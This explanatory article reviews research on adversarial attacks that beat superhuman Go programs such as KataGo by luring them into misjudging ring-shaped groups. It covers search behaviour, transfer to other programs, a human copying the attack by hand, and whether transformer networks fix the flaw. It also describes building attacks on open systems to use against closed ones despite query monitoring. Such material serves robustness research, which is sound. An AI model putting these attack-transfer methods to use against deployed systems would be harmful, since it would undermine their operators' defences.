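0.55 + 0.001 × √N > 0.60 + 0.5 / √N

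This happens when √N reaches about 58.5, or after roughly 3,400 visits. KataGo would never search the saving move with 1,600 visits, and would search it once with 4,096.

The 0.55 is a default value, used because the network hasn't yet evaluated the position after the saving move. KataGo gives an untried move the average value of the current position minus a penalty, which is a constant β times the square root of the total probability of the moves already tried. If that average is 0.60 and the tried moves have a total probability of one half, a β of about 0.07 gives 0.55. Doubling the penalty would delay the first try of the saving move to about 11,000 visits.

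If the value head then returns 0.95, correctly reflecting that the move saves the game, the search sends every further walk there, and the saving move overtakes the favoured one after about 6,900 visits in total. But if the value head is wrong about the new position too and returns 0.55, the search does not try the move again until about 12,000 visits, because its bonus is now only half as large. If the estimates stay the same, ten times as much search gives the move only about three times as many visits, from about 20 after a million visits in total to about 63 after ten million.

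The problem gets much worse if KataGo has to find two such moves in a row. The search tries the second move only after about 3,400 visits to the position that follows the first, and that position gets only 20 visits in a search of a million. At this rate, the search would need about 29 billion visits to try the second move once. Real searches are less rigid because the estimates change as the tree grows, but this shows how an attacker can offset a large increase in search by making the trap slightly deeper.

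In actual games, KataGo often gives its losing moves a win probability above 99 per cent, so its search favours them over the saving move until it finds the capture that follows. To find that capture, the search must predict the adversary's best moves, and it uses KataGo's own policy head for this too.

With unlimited visits, KataGo would eventually examine every continuation and play perfectly, because the search's bonus for a neglected move keeps growing.

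### How far ahead the traps lie

Even with 4,096 visits, KataGo usually detects the danger too late, often just one move before the capture. Wang and colleagues tracked the error in its predictions of the result in games it lost. For most of the game, the error stayed well above the level seen in self-play games, and it came close to that level only 40 to 50 moves before the end.

To measure how much warning KataGo would have needed, a Go expert on the team found the last point in each game at which KataGo could still have won, and counted the moves from there to the capture. The average was 6.4 moves in 25 games that KataGo played with 1,600 visits and lost to an older version of the adversary. It was 8.4 moves in 25 games that KataGo played with ten million visits and lost to the final version. A difference this large would arise by chance about 1.4 per cent of the time.

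Six of the 25 traps in the games with less search were only three moves long, while none in the games with ten million visits was shorter than five. If each position has about 200 legal moves, there are 8 million possible sequences of three moves, which a search of ten million visits could just about cover without guidance. There are about 2.6 × 10^18 possible sequences of eight moves.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the final adversary learned to set longer traps because it trained against victims with up to 131,072 visits, while the older version's victims used at most 256. Part of the difference in trap length could also be a selection effect, since short traps rarely work against a deep search and so rarely appear among the adversary's wins. They expect this effect to be small because the adversary won about three-quarters of its games at ten million visits.

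The adversary's early strategies fit this explanation. Its first traps, which the victim could still escape until just before the capture, almost never worked when the victim used 4,096 visits.

### What extra visits change in decisive positions

The adversary's win rate could fall with more search even if KataGo judges rings no better, because a victim that searches more might build fewer rings or be harder for the adversary to predict. Wang and colleagues therefore tested KataGo on fixed positions from games it had lost with 1,600 visits. The expert chose ten positions at KataGo's last chance to win, favouring those with clearly right and wrong moves. The researchers increased the visits and recorded which move the search ranked first. They repeated the test on the six positions with three-move traps.

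| Visits | Winning move, ten positions | Inconclusive move | Losing move | Winning move, six three-move traps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

An inconclusive move only postpones the decision, for example by making a threat that the opponent has to answer.

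KataGo's search is partly random and the researchers picked positions it had already got wrong, so some of the improvement could come from repeating the search. That can't explain most of the improvement, because KataGo solved only two of the 16 positions with 5,000 visits and 13 with 500,000. It still failed one three-move trap with a million visits, but solved it with 2.5 million.

These positions came from games against the older adversary. Positions from the final version's games were harder for KataGo. The researchers took five from games that version had won against a victim with a million visits and gave KataGo a billion visits on each. It chose a losing move in all five. At 6,500 visits a second, a search of that size would take almost two days per move. Five positions are too few to estimate how often this happens, but in these five, a thousand times as much search did not correct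 the mistakes.

### The adversary's own search

The adversary needs far less search than its victim. When the defended 2022 network used 4,096 visits, the adversary did best with 128 to 600 visits per move, based on about 150 games per setting. More than 600 visits did not help and may have hurt. When the victim used ten million visits, it searched more than 16,000 times as many positions per move as the adversary and still lost most of the games.

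Wang and colleagues conclude that the adversary's strategy does not benefit from looking further ahead. But the adversary's wrong model of the victim could also explain the result. If the adversary predicts the victim's replies wrongly, searching a larger tree may only make it more confident in a bad plan.

The adversary's nine losses to the victim with a million visits support this second explanation. In five of them, the adversary made a mistake in a winning position but found a correct move once it simulated enough of the victim's search. If it had won all five, its win rate over the 50 games would have been 92 per cent instead of 82. So some of the protection that search seems to give the victim comes from the adversary's poor predictions, which an attacker could improve by using more computation.

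### What search costs the attacker

Search increases the computation needed to train the attack. Reaching a 94 per cent win rate against a victim using 4,096 visits took about seven times as much computation as first beating the network without search, partly because games against a searching victim are slower to play.

Extra search helps KataGo much less against this adversary than against ordinary opponents. The adversary's win rates correspond to an Elo lead of about 620 points when the victim uses 4,096 visits and 165 when it uses ten million. The victim therefore gained about 40 points per doubling of visits, or between 30 and 50 allowing for the small number of games. In ordinary play, the rating estimates by Wang and colleagues imply a gain of about 150 points per doubling between 1,600 and 80,000 visits. The comparison is rough because the ordinary figure comes from an older KataGo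 network and a lower range of visits, and because searching with parallel threads weakened the victim at ten million visits.

Search was not a complete defence for later networks trained on cyclic positions either. Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary that still won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 network with 65,536 visits.

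## Does the attack work by hand, on other programs and in other games?

The cyclic adversary learned only from games against KataGo, so Wang and colleagues tested whether its strategy also worked against programs with separately trained networks and whether a human could copy it. If the strategy merely exploited quirks of one network, it would fail against the other programs, and a human would struggle to use it.

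### Against unfamiliar programs

Wang and colleagues ran the finished adversary, without further training, against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, two programs that follow AlphaZero's design but have their own networks. Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits a move, and ELF used 80,000. At these settings, each program won most of its games against the 2022 KataGo network with 128 visits, which is roughly the level where Wang and colleagues say superhuman play begins.

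The adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 per cent) and 5 of 142 against ELF (3.5 per cent). These rates are uncertain because there were so few wins, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of about 3 to 12 per cent for Leela Zero and about 1 to 8 per cent for ELF.

The adversary's search also used KataGo's network to predict every reply, so it planned for moves that Leela Zero and ELF often didn't play. Tony Wang wrote in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong post from February 2023, that giving the search each opponent's own network would have taken a lot of extra programming, and that he was not sure it would have helped.

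These win rates are low, but they are still too high for a player this weak. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) say in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that even the best humans would struggle to win 1 per cent of games against such programs. Tony Wang pointed out that someone who won 3.5 per cent of games against the world's top human, then rated 3828, would be rated about 3245 and rank in the world's top 250. Leela Zero and ELF are stronger than any human, so the adversary's results against them imply an even higher rating, yet it loses to amateurs. It won its games against both programs with the cyclic attack, so both must share the weakness to some degree.

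Wu tested this more directly by running Leela Zero, ELF and a third program, MiniGo, on positions that contained rings. He reported in the same discussion that all three misjudged them as badly as KataGo did. He suggested that the adversary rarely won partly because it has to get its opponent to build a ring first, which some programs' playing styles may happen to make harder. He thought a bigger reason was that the adversary had trained only against KataGo, and he predicted that one trained against Leela Zero or ELF would win consistently.

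Attacks can also carry over from one KataGo network to another, but not equally well in both directions. Tseng and colleagues tested two adversaries that both use rings. The first, trained against a network the researchers had hardened, won 66 per cent of games against KataGo's official network from December 2023 when that network used 256 visits, and 36 per cent at 4,096. The second, trained against the December 2023 network, won only 5 per cent of games against the hardened one.

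A third adversary uses what Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then forbid it to recapture. It beat the December 2023 network but won no games against the 2022 network, even when that network used only 4 visits.

### An amateur beats KataGo

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the cyclic attack by studying the adversary's game records, then played without help from a computer. His main opponent was JBXKata005, a KataGo bot that someone outside the team ran on the online server KGS, where it was the strongest bot at the time. Pelrine won 14 of their 15 games. The sample is small, but the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval for his win rate is still 68 per cent.

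Pelrine then gave the bot a handicap of free stones on the board before the game started. He tried three, five and nine stones and won every time. Wang and colleagues note that a human professional with nine extra stones would win virtually every game against any opponent. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits a move. For KataGo, that is nearly 800 times the estimated threshold for superhuman play.

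In 2026, Shin Jinseo, the world's top player, received a two-stone handicap against KataGo and won two of their three games. Nate Morse, a Go teacher interviewed by Lantz in *go lives*, values that handicap at about 18 points and calls Shin's 11.5-point win in the third game "absolutely absurd". He also thinks KataGo played less aggressively than it could have, because the organisers had turned down some of its settings for handicap games. By comparison, an amateur who knew the cyclic attack could beat KataGo even after giving it nine stones, though that was a different version from the one Shin played, which came after years of training on ring positions.

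### What the player does

Wang and colleagues give the outline of the method, and *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* fills in some details:

1. Build a small group inside the program's area, with barely enough room to live, and let the program surround it. The surrounding stones form the ring.
2. Loosely surround the ring from outside. The outer stones don't need to make eyes, but they must stop the ring from connecting to the program's other groups.
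3. Start filling the ring's liberties. A careful count may suggest that the program will win the race to capture, but it usually plays elsewhere instead of fighting. Some of its moves are threats that need an answer, and the player can ignore most of the others.
4. Make the capture certain before the program notices the danger.

Meanwhile, the player has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

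If the inner group can live, the program cannot save the ring by capturing that group. The ring must then make two eyes or break out. The trained adversary usually succeeds with an inner group that a human would consider dead.

Wang and colleagues annotate four of Pelrine's games, which all follow this pattern:

| Opponent | Inner group set up | Ring surrounded | Program resigns |
|---|---|---|---|
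| KataGo, 100,000 visits | Move 36 | Move 122 | Move 210 |
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | Move 61 | Move 156 | Move 199 |
| JBXKata005, even game | Move 41 | Move 133 | Move 237 |
| JBXKata005 with nine extra stones | Move 38 | Move 141 | Move 227 |

In the first game, Pelrine arranged the stones so that completing the ring was KataGo's best move. KataGo's mistake was failing to defend the ring later.

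Against Leela Zero, he took a risk at move 95 by surrounding the ring instead of playing a safe connecting move. Leela Zero could then have saved itself by capturing one of the surrounding groups, but it didn't. In the nine-stone game, his outer wall was full of holes at move 141, and the bot could easily have made eyes inside it or captured important stones. Giving a strong human either chance would have been a serious error.

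### How hard is it to learn?

The Financial Times broke the story in February 2023. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* stressed that Pelrine had no computer help during the games. American Go E-Journal's *Man beats machine in human victory over AI* (2023) described him as one level below the top amateur rank. It also repeated the Financial Times's claim that most widely used AI systems, including ChatGPT, share the weakness. Pelrine's games don't support this claim, because all his opponents were Go programs.

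Pelrine thought that an intermediate player could use the method. Slashdot's *Man Beats Machine at Go in Human Victory over AI* (2023) quotes him as saying that it is "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn. The LessWrong post, however, says that its readers probably couldn't do it, and compares Pelrine's rank to that of an international master in chess. Gleave, McLean and colleagues report that many Go enthusiasts have since beaten strong programs this way, which supports Pelrine's view, but they don't give the players' ranks.

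Commenters on the post also disputed whether a human had really beaten KataGo. One objected that the strategy came from an algorithm that had used 7 to 14 per cent as much computation as KataGo's training. The post's author replied that chess players also prepare with computers and still get the credit for their wins. A player cannot memorise a winning reply to every possible position, so she has to learn a general idea and work out how to apply it on the board. The computation only had to be done once, and anyone could study the game records for free after they were made public.

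### Other players and other programs

According to Wang and colleagues, other people have reproduced the attack by hand against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF, Sai and the Chinese program FineArt. Professionals regularly play FineArt online with a two-stone handicap in their favour, and Morse told Lantz that it still wins about 90 per cent of those games. But people tend to publish the games they win, so we can't tell from these reports how often the attack fails.

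The evidence on Golaxy, another Chinese program, is weaker. In February 2023, Tony Wang pointed to a video in which Golaxy, FineArt and KataGo all misjudge positions containing rings. He warned that the video did not prove an opponent could bring about such a position from the start of a game. Players later managed this against FineArt, but for Golaxy the researchers report only the misjudged positions. The person who posted the video also appears to have beaten several versions of KataGo by hand after giving them nine handicap stones.

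Programs of this type have shared other weaknesses. Tony Wang mentions ladders and the "Flying Dagger", a complicated opening sequence in the corner. Developers have since fixed both in leading programs with targeted measures. Tseng and colleagues found the Flying Dagger weakness again in an agent they trained from scratch with a transformer, a different type of network. They had not given it the special practice positions that KataGo's developers use. Ryan Li, a 4-dan professional, played the sequence against this agent, gained a large early lead and won. He lost a second game in which he had agreed to avoid the sequence.

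Li's win depended on one sequence, and extra training on it had already fixed that weakness in KataGo. The cyclic attack doesn't depend on a fixed order of moves. Tony Wang called it the first exploit known to the team that, without repeating specific sequences, consistently beats top programs using substantial search.

### By hand against later networks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began training it on positions from the cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the later networks. Pelrine tried to copy three of their attacks against the December 2023 network, with very different results.

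He found the gift attack fairly easy to carry out when KataGo played without search, but several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. KataGo has to search the area enough to rate the gift highly, but not enough to find the danger, which is only a few moves ahead. An attacker therefore has to balance how highly KataGo rates moves all over the board. Tseng and colleagues think their adversary can do this much more precisely than a human.

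The second attack uses a ring with carefully shaped stones around it. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to win with it against KataGo at 512 visits. In the game he won, his final threat against the ring was also a natural move for another purpose, which may have made KataGo less likely to search lines that attacked the ring. The trained adversary doesn't seem to use this double threat, so Pelrine either missed part of its method or could not exploit blind spots as narrow as those it had found. When the researchers gave KataGo 4,096 visits at the critical point of his game, it made the same mistake.

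The third attack makes the ring and the group inside it much bigger. Pelrine won on his third attempt, against KataGo with 4,096 visits. His main difficulty was keeping the inner group small enough that KataGo could not invade it or connect the ring to its other stones. He also gave his surrounding groups plenty of liberties so that KataGo could not easily escape by capturing one of them.

The adversary that found this third attack had trained against a later network, from May 2024, so Pelrine was also using the attack on a different victim. His earlier attempts may have helped him, and one person's results are a rough measure of difficulty. Still, training networks on known ring positions made one version of the attack very hard for him to copy, while another remained feasible.

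Pelrine also beat the transformer agent with a ring when the agent used 65,536 visits. He found this the easiest of the four attacks, and the agent had no special training against rings.

### Attacking a program that the attacker cannot inspect

Pelrine never needed the victim's weights, its network outputs or a large number of practice games against it. Wang and colleagues conclude that an attacker could develop an attack on an open-source system and then use it against a closed one. Hiding the closed system's network, limiting the number of games against it and watching for suspicious queries would not interfere with developing the attack.

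In February 2023, while the researchers were still trying to get access to FineArt, other players beat it by hand with a strategy developed against KataGo.

Even a low success rate against unfamiliar programs could matter if the adversary can play repeatedly and a single failure does serious damage. If the adversary wins 3.5 per cent of games and the games are independent, it has about a 50 per cent chance of winning at least once in 20 games. The same attack would usually fail against a system that allows only one attempt.

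Gleave, McLean and colleagues add that the open system must be "sufficiently similar" to the closed one. Nobody has a reliable way to measure this in advance, so an attacker would have to test the attack on the closed system. The cyclic attack worked on programs whose developers had trained them separately, whereas the gift attack failed even on an older KataGo network.

### Beyond Go

The cyclic attack cannot carry over to chess, which has no connected groups or liberties. The method of training an adversary against a fixed victim might still work there.

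Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they thought it would be unusually hard to exploit. It is far stronger than any human, and it learned in a game where every opponent is trying to beat it. If even KataGo has such a weakness, less capable systems probably do too. But Wang and colleagues accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, and they left strong programs in other games to future work.

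In other games, the robot adversaries described earlier beat their opponents, and *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* reports an attacker that won about 90 per cent of its games against ByteRL in a card game. Neither result involved a superhuman board-game program with tree search. In chess, Timbers and colleagues could exploit their replica of AlphaZero only at an early stage of its training, so it is still unknown whether a fully trained chess program of this kind has a comparable weakness.

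Other studies look for errors by comparing a program's play with known correct answers, without trying to win games. A University of Alberta (2024) research summary lists two that compare Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program in AlphaZero's style, with endgame tablebases. A tablebase stores the result of perfect play for every position with only a few pieces left, so researchers can check whether the program's move throws away a win or a draw. The summary also lists a thesis that tests KataGo on Go endgame puzzles with known solutions.

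Such tests can reveal mistakes that no human would notice. But a mistake becomes an attack only if an opponent can steer the game to that position, the program still makes the mistake with its normal amount of search, and it loses the game because of it. For the same reasons, the altered Go positions of Lan and colleagues and the Golaxy video don't amount to wins in actual games.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, the 2026 study of networks that learn chess from written move sequences, tested whether an opponent could force them to make illegal moves. Against networks trained on random games, its strongest attack succeeded in 97 to 100 per cent of attempts. An opponent that played random legal moves succeeded in 67 to 98 per cent, so many of these failures did not require a deliberate attack. A program like AlphaZero considers only legal moves, so it cannot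 fail this way, and the result is weak evidence of whether it would lose games to an adversary.

The size of the game probably matters too. When Tseng and colleagues tested their adversaries on smaller Go boards, two adversaries began to win with their characteristic attacks at 11 by 11, while another needed at least 15 by 15. On 7 by 7 and 8 by 8 boards, adversaries sometimes won, but by playing ordinary Go with a favourable komi. Wu considers 8 by 8 Go "tentatively" solved, because KataGo seems to have learned most of the best opening lines. A program that plays almost perfectly has few weaknesses to exploit, so a failed attack in a small game is weak evidence about larger ones.

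## Why do the agents misjudge these positions, and does a different network help?

The cyclic attack beats programs that different teams trained separately, so the weakness probably comes from something those programs share. Tseng and colleagues point out that the vulnerable programs use convolutional networks and AlphaZero-style training. FineArt and Golaxy are closed-source, but they probably follow the same design. The cause could be the network, the way it learns or a combination of the two.

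### Counting liberties by passing messages

David Wu, KataGo's developer, suspects that KataGo misjudges these positions because its network is convolutional. Each layer of such a network combines information from a point and the eight points around it, so information about a distant stone travels only one point per layer. KataGo also averages information across the whole board, but this doesn't solve the problem because an average doesn't show which stones are connected.

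To judge whether a group is in danger, the network needs to know how many liberties the whole group has. Wu thinks it learns to count them stone by stone, adding each stone's liberties to the count arriving from one side and passing the sum to the stone on the other side.

Take three stones in a row with 1, 0 and 2 liberties, none of them shared:

1. Going right, the first stone passes on 1. The middle stone adds 0 and passes 1 to the third.
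2. Going left, the third stone passes on 2. The middle stone adds 0 and passes 2 to the first.
3. Each stone adds its own liberties to the counts it has received. The first gets 1 + 2, the middle 0 + 1 + 2 and the third 2 + 1, so all three reach the correct total of 3.

After that, the counts stop changing. The relay also works for a group with branches, because only one path connects any two stones.

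If the third stone is also joined to the first, the counts no longer have an end to stop at. (A real ring needs more stones, but the arithmetic is similar.) After three rounds, the count reaching each stone from either side has gone all the way round the ring and includes that stone's own liberties. The first stone's total is therefore 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. After six rounds, it is 1 + 6 + 6 = 13. The ring still has only 3 liberties, but the count makes it look very safe.

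KataGo's 2022 network is deep enough for this to happen even in a large ring. If each of its 40 blocks contains two convolutional layers, as AlphaZero's blocks do, a count can travel about 80 points, which is more than twice round a ring of 30 stones.

A correct method would have to record where each liberty came from, or which parts of the ring a count had already passed through. Wu expects this to be harder to learn and to use more of the network's capacity. It would also rarely help, because large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason occur, by his estimate, in less than 0.1 per cent of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only once every few years.

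Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, should cause no trouble, because a few layers are enough to cover the whole shape and the training games contain huge numbers of such rings.

Wu therefore thinks that convolution makes the faulty method easy to learn, and that training provides too few examples to correct it. In early 2023 he was more than 70 per cent confident in this general account, though he allowed that the details might be wrong.

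### Does KataGo's behaviour fit a miscount?

Wu's best evidence comes from editing positions that KataGo misjudged. When he broke the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, KataGo usually judged the position correctly. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties lay outside the ring or between it and the inner group.

A critic of Wu's theory pointed out that KataGo can solve simpler life-and-death problems in which a group has liberties on the inside, so counting liberties can't be the whole problem. Wu replied that those problems contain no large ring. If KataGo handles inner liberties correctly there but fails once the group closes on itself, the ring must make the difference.

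The edits show which shape causes the error, but they don't show that the network is counting liberties. KataGo's estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, which a simple miscount explains poorly. KataGo's input marks groups with one, two or three liberties, which should correct an inflated count once the ring is down to three. The network may instead be relaying some other sign of safety, such as eyes or connections to living stones, which could go wrong on a ring in the same way.

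Wang and colleagues also looked for the error inside the network. They found differences in a few channels (grids of numbers that a layer computes) at layer 26, and adversarial training changed the same channels. The error therefore seems to be fairly localized. But this finding doesn't show what those channels calculate, so it supports Wu's account only weakly.

If the problem is that information spreads slowly between nearby points, convolutional networks with larger kernels might help, because each layer combines information from a wider area. The researchers who developed the attack tried such networks and saw no improvement. However, they trained them on old KataGo self-play games, so the networks may have learned the weakness from the data. Larger kernels also don't force a network to use a different method to judge these positions.

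### Why self-play may never correct the mistake

Training should remove a faulty method if it loses enough games, but games that exposed this fault may have been too rare. If Wu's estimate is right, fewer than about 57,000 of the 2022 network's 56.6 million training games contained a large ring that was not already safe.

The network may have learned little from those games, because its value head learns from who wins. To learn that a ring is in danger, the network needs games in which the opponent captures the ring. In self-play, the opponent uses the same network, which also rates the ring as safe, so its search explores few attacks on the ring. The ring survives and its owner often wins, which seems to confirm the mistaken evaluation.

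Tseng and colleagues similarly suggest that playing only against an opponent of identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration and leave training stuck. Wang and colleagues add that self-play tends to find the easy exploits, and the program then learns to defend against them. The remaining weaknesses are therefore mostly ones that self-play rarely comes across.

In theory, self-play can do better than this. In fictitious play, an idealised version from 1951, each player repeatedly chooses the best reply to the average of the opponent's past play. In two-player zero-sum games, these averages converge to a Nash equilibrium, and no opponent can exploit a player who follows an equilibrium strategy.

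Rock-paper-scissors shows why the average matters. Suppose each new version of a player learns only to beat the version before it. If the first plays rock, the second plays paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock again, so the player never becomes harder to exploit. If each version instead learns to beat the average play of all earlier versions, the shares of rock, paper and scissors gradually approach one third each, a mixture that no opponent can expect to beat.

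Programs like KataGo differ from the ideal in two ways. They train on a window of recent games rather than an average over their whole history, and each new network improves only slightly on the last, whereas the theory requires the best possible reply. A best reply to the 2022 network would beat it at least as often as the cyclic adversary does, but self-play had not found one.

KataGo's problem therefore seems to be a strategy it never learned, rather than cycling through strategies. It is more like two players who know rock and paper but have never tried scissors. They both settle on paper, draw every game and have no reason to change, so an outsider who plays scissors beats either of them every time.

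### Should strong play be transitive?

According to Wang and colleagues, Czarnecki and colleagues argued in 2020 that real-world games such as Go become more transitive as players get stronger. Self-play might still run into rock-paper-scissors patterns early in training, but results between highly capable players would mostly follow a single ranking. If so, a program as strong as KataGo should lose regularly only to a stronger one.

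The attacks are hard to reconcile with a broad reading of this claim, because amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. This loop includes players from novice level to far beyond the best human.

The adversary trained to beat one opponent rather than to play well, so even if the claim fails in general, results might still be largely transitive among programs and people who try to play good Go against everyone. But this wouldn't protect a program from a weak player who specialises in beating it, and self-play doesn't produce such specialists.

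### A Go program without a convolutional body

When Wu proposed his explanation, he said he didn't know whether a transformer would do better, and he knew of no one who had tried one in Go. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, use an attention mechanism that lets every part of the input draw information directly from every other part within a single layer. A transformer can therefore compare opposite sides of a ring without relaying information through the stones between them.

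Studies of image classifiers gave some reason to expect that a transformer would help. Several found transformers modestly more robust than convolutional networks to altered images, though other researchers dispute this.

Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go agent with a vision transformer, a type of transformer designed for images. The network divides the board into squares of two by two points and applies 16 layers of attention to them. They kept KataGo's input features and output layers and replaced everything in between. The agent learned only from self-play games, so it couldn't pick up the weakness from KataGo's games.

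Training began with a 4-layer network to save computation, then moved to 8 layers and finally 16. Each larger network trained on the smaller networks' games before generating its own. The whole run took 563 V100 GPU-days, less than 3 per cent of the compute estimated for KataGo's 2022 network.

The result was a strong player that needed a lot of search. The researchers estimate its rating at 3863 with 32,768 visits a move, just below the highest rating any human had reached (3877). With 65,536 visits, the estimate rises to 3974. KataGo's network from December 2023 needs only 64 visits to reach a similar level. The project's web page *Vision transformer* gives the agent's rating at 32,768 visits as 3877, which may be a mix-up with the human record.

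Results against human players support the estimate. Using 65,536 visits over 64 search threads, the agent played 1,000 ranked games on KGS and reached ninth place on the server. It also beat the 7-dan professional Yilun Yang and won one of two games against Ryan Li. These results suggest top professional strength but don't clearly establish that the agent is superhuman.

### The transformer loses to rings too

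Without further training, the original cyclic adversary won 2.5 per cent of its games against the transformer agent with 512 visits. This is close to its results against ELF and Leela Zero. On the website, *Vision transformer* shows four of these wins, by 86.5 to 130.5 points, and four losses, by 261.5 to 337.5.

Tseng and colleagues then continued training the adversary against the transformer. The new adversary won 78 per cent of games against the agent with 65,536 visits. It tends to produce crowded boards with small groups inside the ring.

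One game on the website shows how badly the agent can misjudge a ring. The adversary claimed the centre at move 17 and had finished its inner group by move 49. The agent completed the ring around this group at move 248 and captured the group at move 255, which would normally save the ring. But the adversary played back into the empty space and built a second inner group. By move 283 the agent could no longer save the ring, and the adversary captured it at move 335.

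To check whether the new adversary exploits a weakness specific to transformers, the researchers trained a small convolutional network as a control, with similar self-play settings. It was also highly vulnerable to the adversary trained against the transformer, so the attack doesn't depend on the type of network.

The control run also showed that the transformer was less efficient for ordinary play at this scale. After 121 GPU-days, the 10-block convolutional network was about as strong as the 8-layer transformer, which had five times as many parameters and had taken more computation to train.

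Both kinds of network became vulnerable early in training and showed no sign of recovering. Each time the researchers switched to a larger transformer with new random weights, the weakness disappeared for a while, then returned as the network learned from the earlier games. Stronger checkpoints generally lost to the original adversary more often than weaker checkpoints did.

The researchers don't establish why the weakness grows as the networks get stronger. One possibility is that stronger networks, like improving human players, stop wasting moves on stones that look dead, such as the adversary's inner group.

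However, the convolutional control network became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did. Tseng and colleagues conclude that transformers may be marginally more robust than convolutional networks of the same strength.

### Was the transformer too shallow?

Tseng and colleagues found that the transformer was still highly vulnerable on 13 by 13 boards, much as the 2022 KataGo network had been on 12 by 12. If the problem were that 16 layers are too few to trace a long ring, the transformer should have done better on small boards, where rings are shorter.

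They also built a position with a ring on an 11 by 11 board. Black is winning, but the agent with 512 visits gave White a 79.9 per cent chance of winning, averaged over ten trials. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, White's estimated chance fell to 1.7 per cent. Wu had made the same kind of edit to test KataGo, and the result shows that the transformer has trouble with the ring itself.

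More search corrected the mistake in this position. With 2,048 visits, the agent put White's chances at 6.5 per cent even with the ring intact. An actual attack is harder to escape because the adversary chooses positions where the danger is further ahead.

These tests suggest that a slightly deeper transformer would not solve the problem. Tseng and colleagues accept that a much deeper one, or another design, might still work.

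The experiment shows that convolution isn't necessary for the weakness, since a program without a convolutional body has it too. The broader idea behind Wu's explanation, that the network learned a shortcut that fails on rings, could still be right. A transformer can compare distant stones directly, but it can also learn to pass counts between neighbouring parts of the board. If that method works in nearly all its training games, training puts little pressure on it to learn another.

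Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause, but say the weakness may come from deep learning more generally. Their experiment can't separate these possibilities because both the transformer and the control network learned from self-play.

### Mixing convolution and attention

*ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024; neither Wu is KataGo's developer) combines the two kinds of network by alternating convolutional blocks, which handle local patterns, with transformer blocks, which connect the whole board. Each point has its own entry in the transformer blocks, whereas the vision transformer merges neighbouring points.

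The order of the blocks mattered. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the same paper, compared several six-block networks on a 9 by 9 board. Each network learned from a million self-play games and then played 2,000 games against four KataGo networks, at two seconds a move. In the table, C stands for a convolutional block and T for a transformer block.

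| Order of blocks | Time per evaluation | Games won against KataGo |
|---|---|---|
| CCCCCC | 3.1 ms | 54.6% |
| CCCCCT | 3.7 ms | 56.0% |
| CCCCTT | 4.2 ms | 51.8% |
| CCTCCT | 4.6 ms | 60.8% |
| TCCCCT | 4.6 ms | 43.9% |
| TTTTTT | 8.1 ms | 39.9% |

The best of the six designs alternates two convolutional blocks with one transformer block. It won more games than the purely convolutional network even though each evaluation took about 50 per cent longer. The pure transformer did worst, which agrees with Tseng and colleagues' finding that transformers are less efficient at Go. Ju and colleagues suggest that a network needs to recognise local patterns before it can make good use of attention over the whole board.

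For the full-size board, Wu and colleagues compared a ten-block convolutional network with a ten-block mixed one. To save computation, they trained both on a million human games instead of through self-play. The games were between players ranked 7 to 9 dan on the Tygem server. They report that the mixed network won 56.7 per cent of its games against the convolutional one.

The test of both networks on rings used 24 starting positions from the cyclic adversary's games against KataGo, each with a ring already on the board. The adversary played 30 games from each position against each network, or 720 games per network. It won 70.4 per cent of its games against the convolutional network and 23.9 per cent against the mixed one.

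The networks also predicted who would own each point at the end of the game, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. In the ring games, Ju and colleagues measured a mean squared error of 2.58 for the convolutional network's predictions and 1.07 for the mixed network's. A confident prediction of the wrong owner gives an error of 4. A network that predicted 0 everywhere would have an error of 1, so the mixed network did no better than that on average. Its error would also fit a network that was right about most rings and confidently wrong about roughly a quarter, which is close to the share of games the mixed network lost.

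The mixed network also did better on ladders. The researchers froze both networks and trained a small extra output on each to predict whether a stone caught in a ladder could escape. Accuracy was 59 per cent using the convolutional network's internal information and 80 per cent using the mixed network's. Half the stones in the data could escape, so random guessing would score about 50 per cent. A ladder can run across the entire board, so this result supports the claim that attention helps with distant relationships in general.

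### How much protection does the mixed network offer?

The reduction in losses is large, but the test was much easier to withstand than a real attack, because the adversary had trained against KataGo and nobody retrained it against the mixed network. The original adversary won only 2.5 per cent of games against the vision transformer, but further training produced one that won 78 per cent, even though the transformer was then searching far more. A new adversary might therefore exceed the 23.9 per cent figure for the mixed network.

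The two sets of results can't be compared directly either. The vision transformer played whole games, in which the adversary first had to get it to build a ring, while the mixed network started from positions that already had one. The mixed network lost 23.9 per cent of the time from those positions, but its loss rate over whole games could be much lower.

The reported margins of about 3 percentage points for both loss rates were calculated as if all 720 games were independent, but the games came from only 24 starting positions. A network that handles one position badly may lose most of the 30 games played from that position. The real uncertainty is therefore larger, though it probably doesn't explain a difference of more than 46 points.

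The full-size networks were also not shown to be superhuman. Their KataGo opponents were small 10-block networks from early in KataGo's training, and Tseng and colleagues note that the system's strength was not validated. A network's resistance might change as the network becomes stronger, as happened in the transformer experiment.

### Is self-play to blame?

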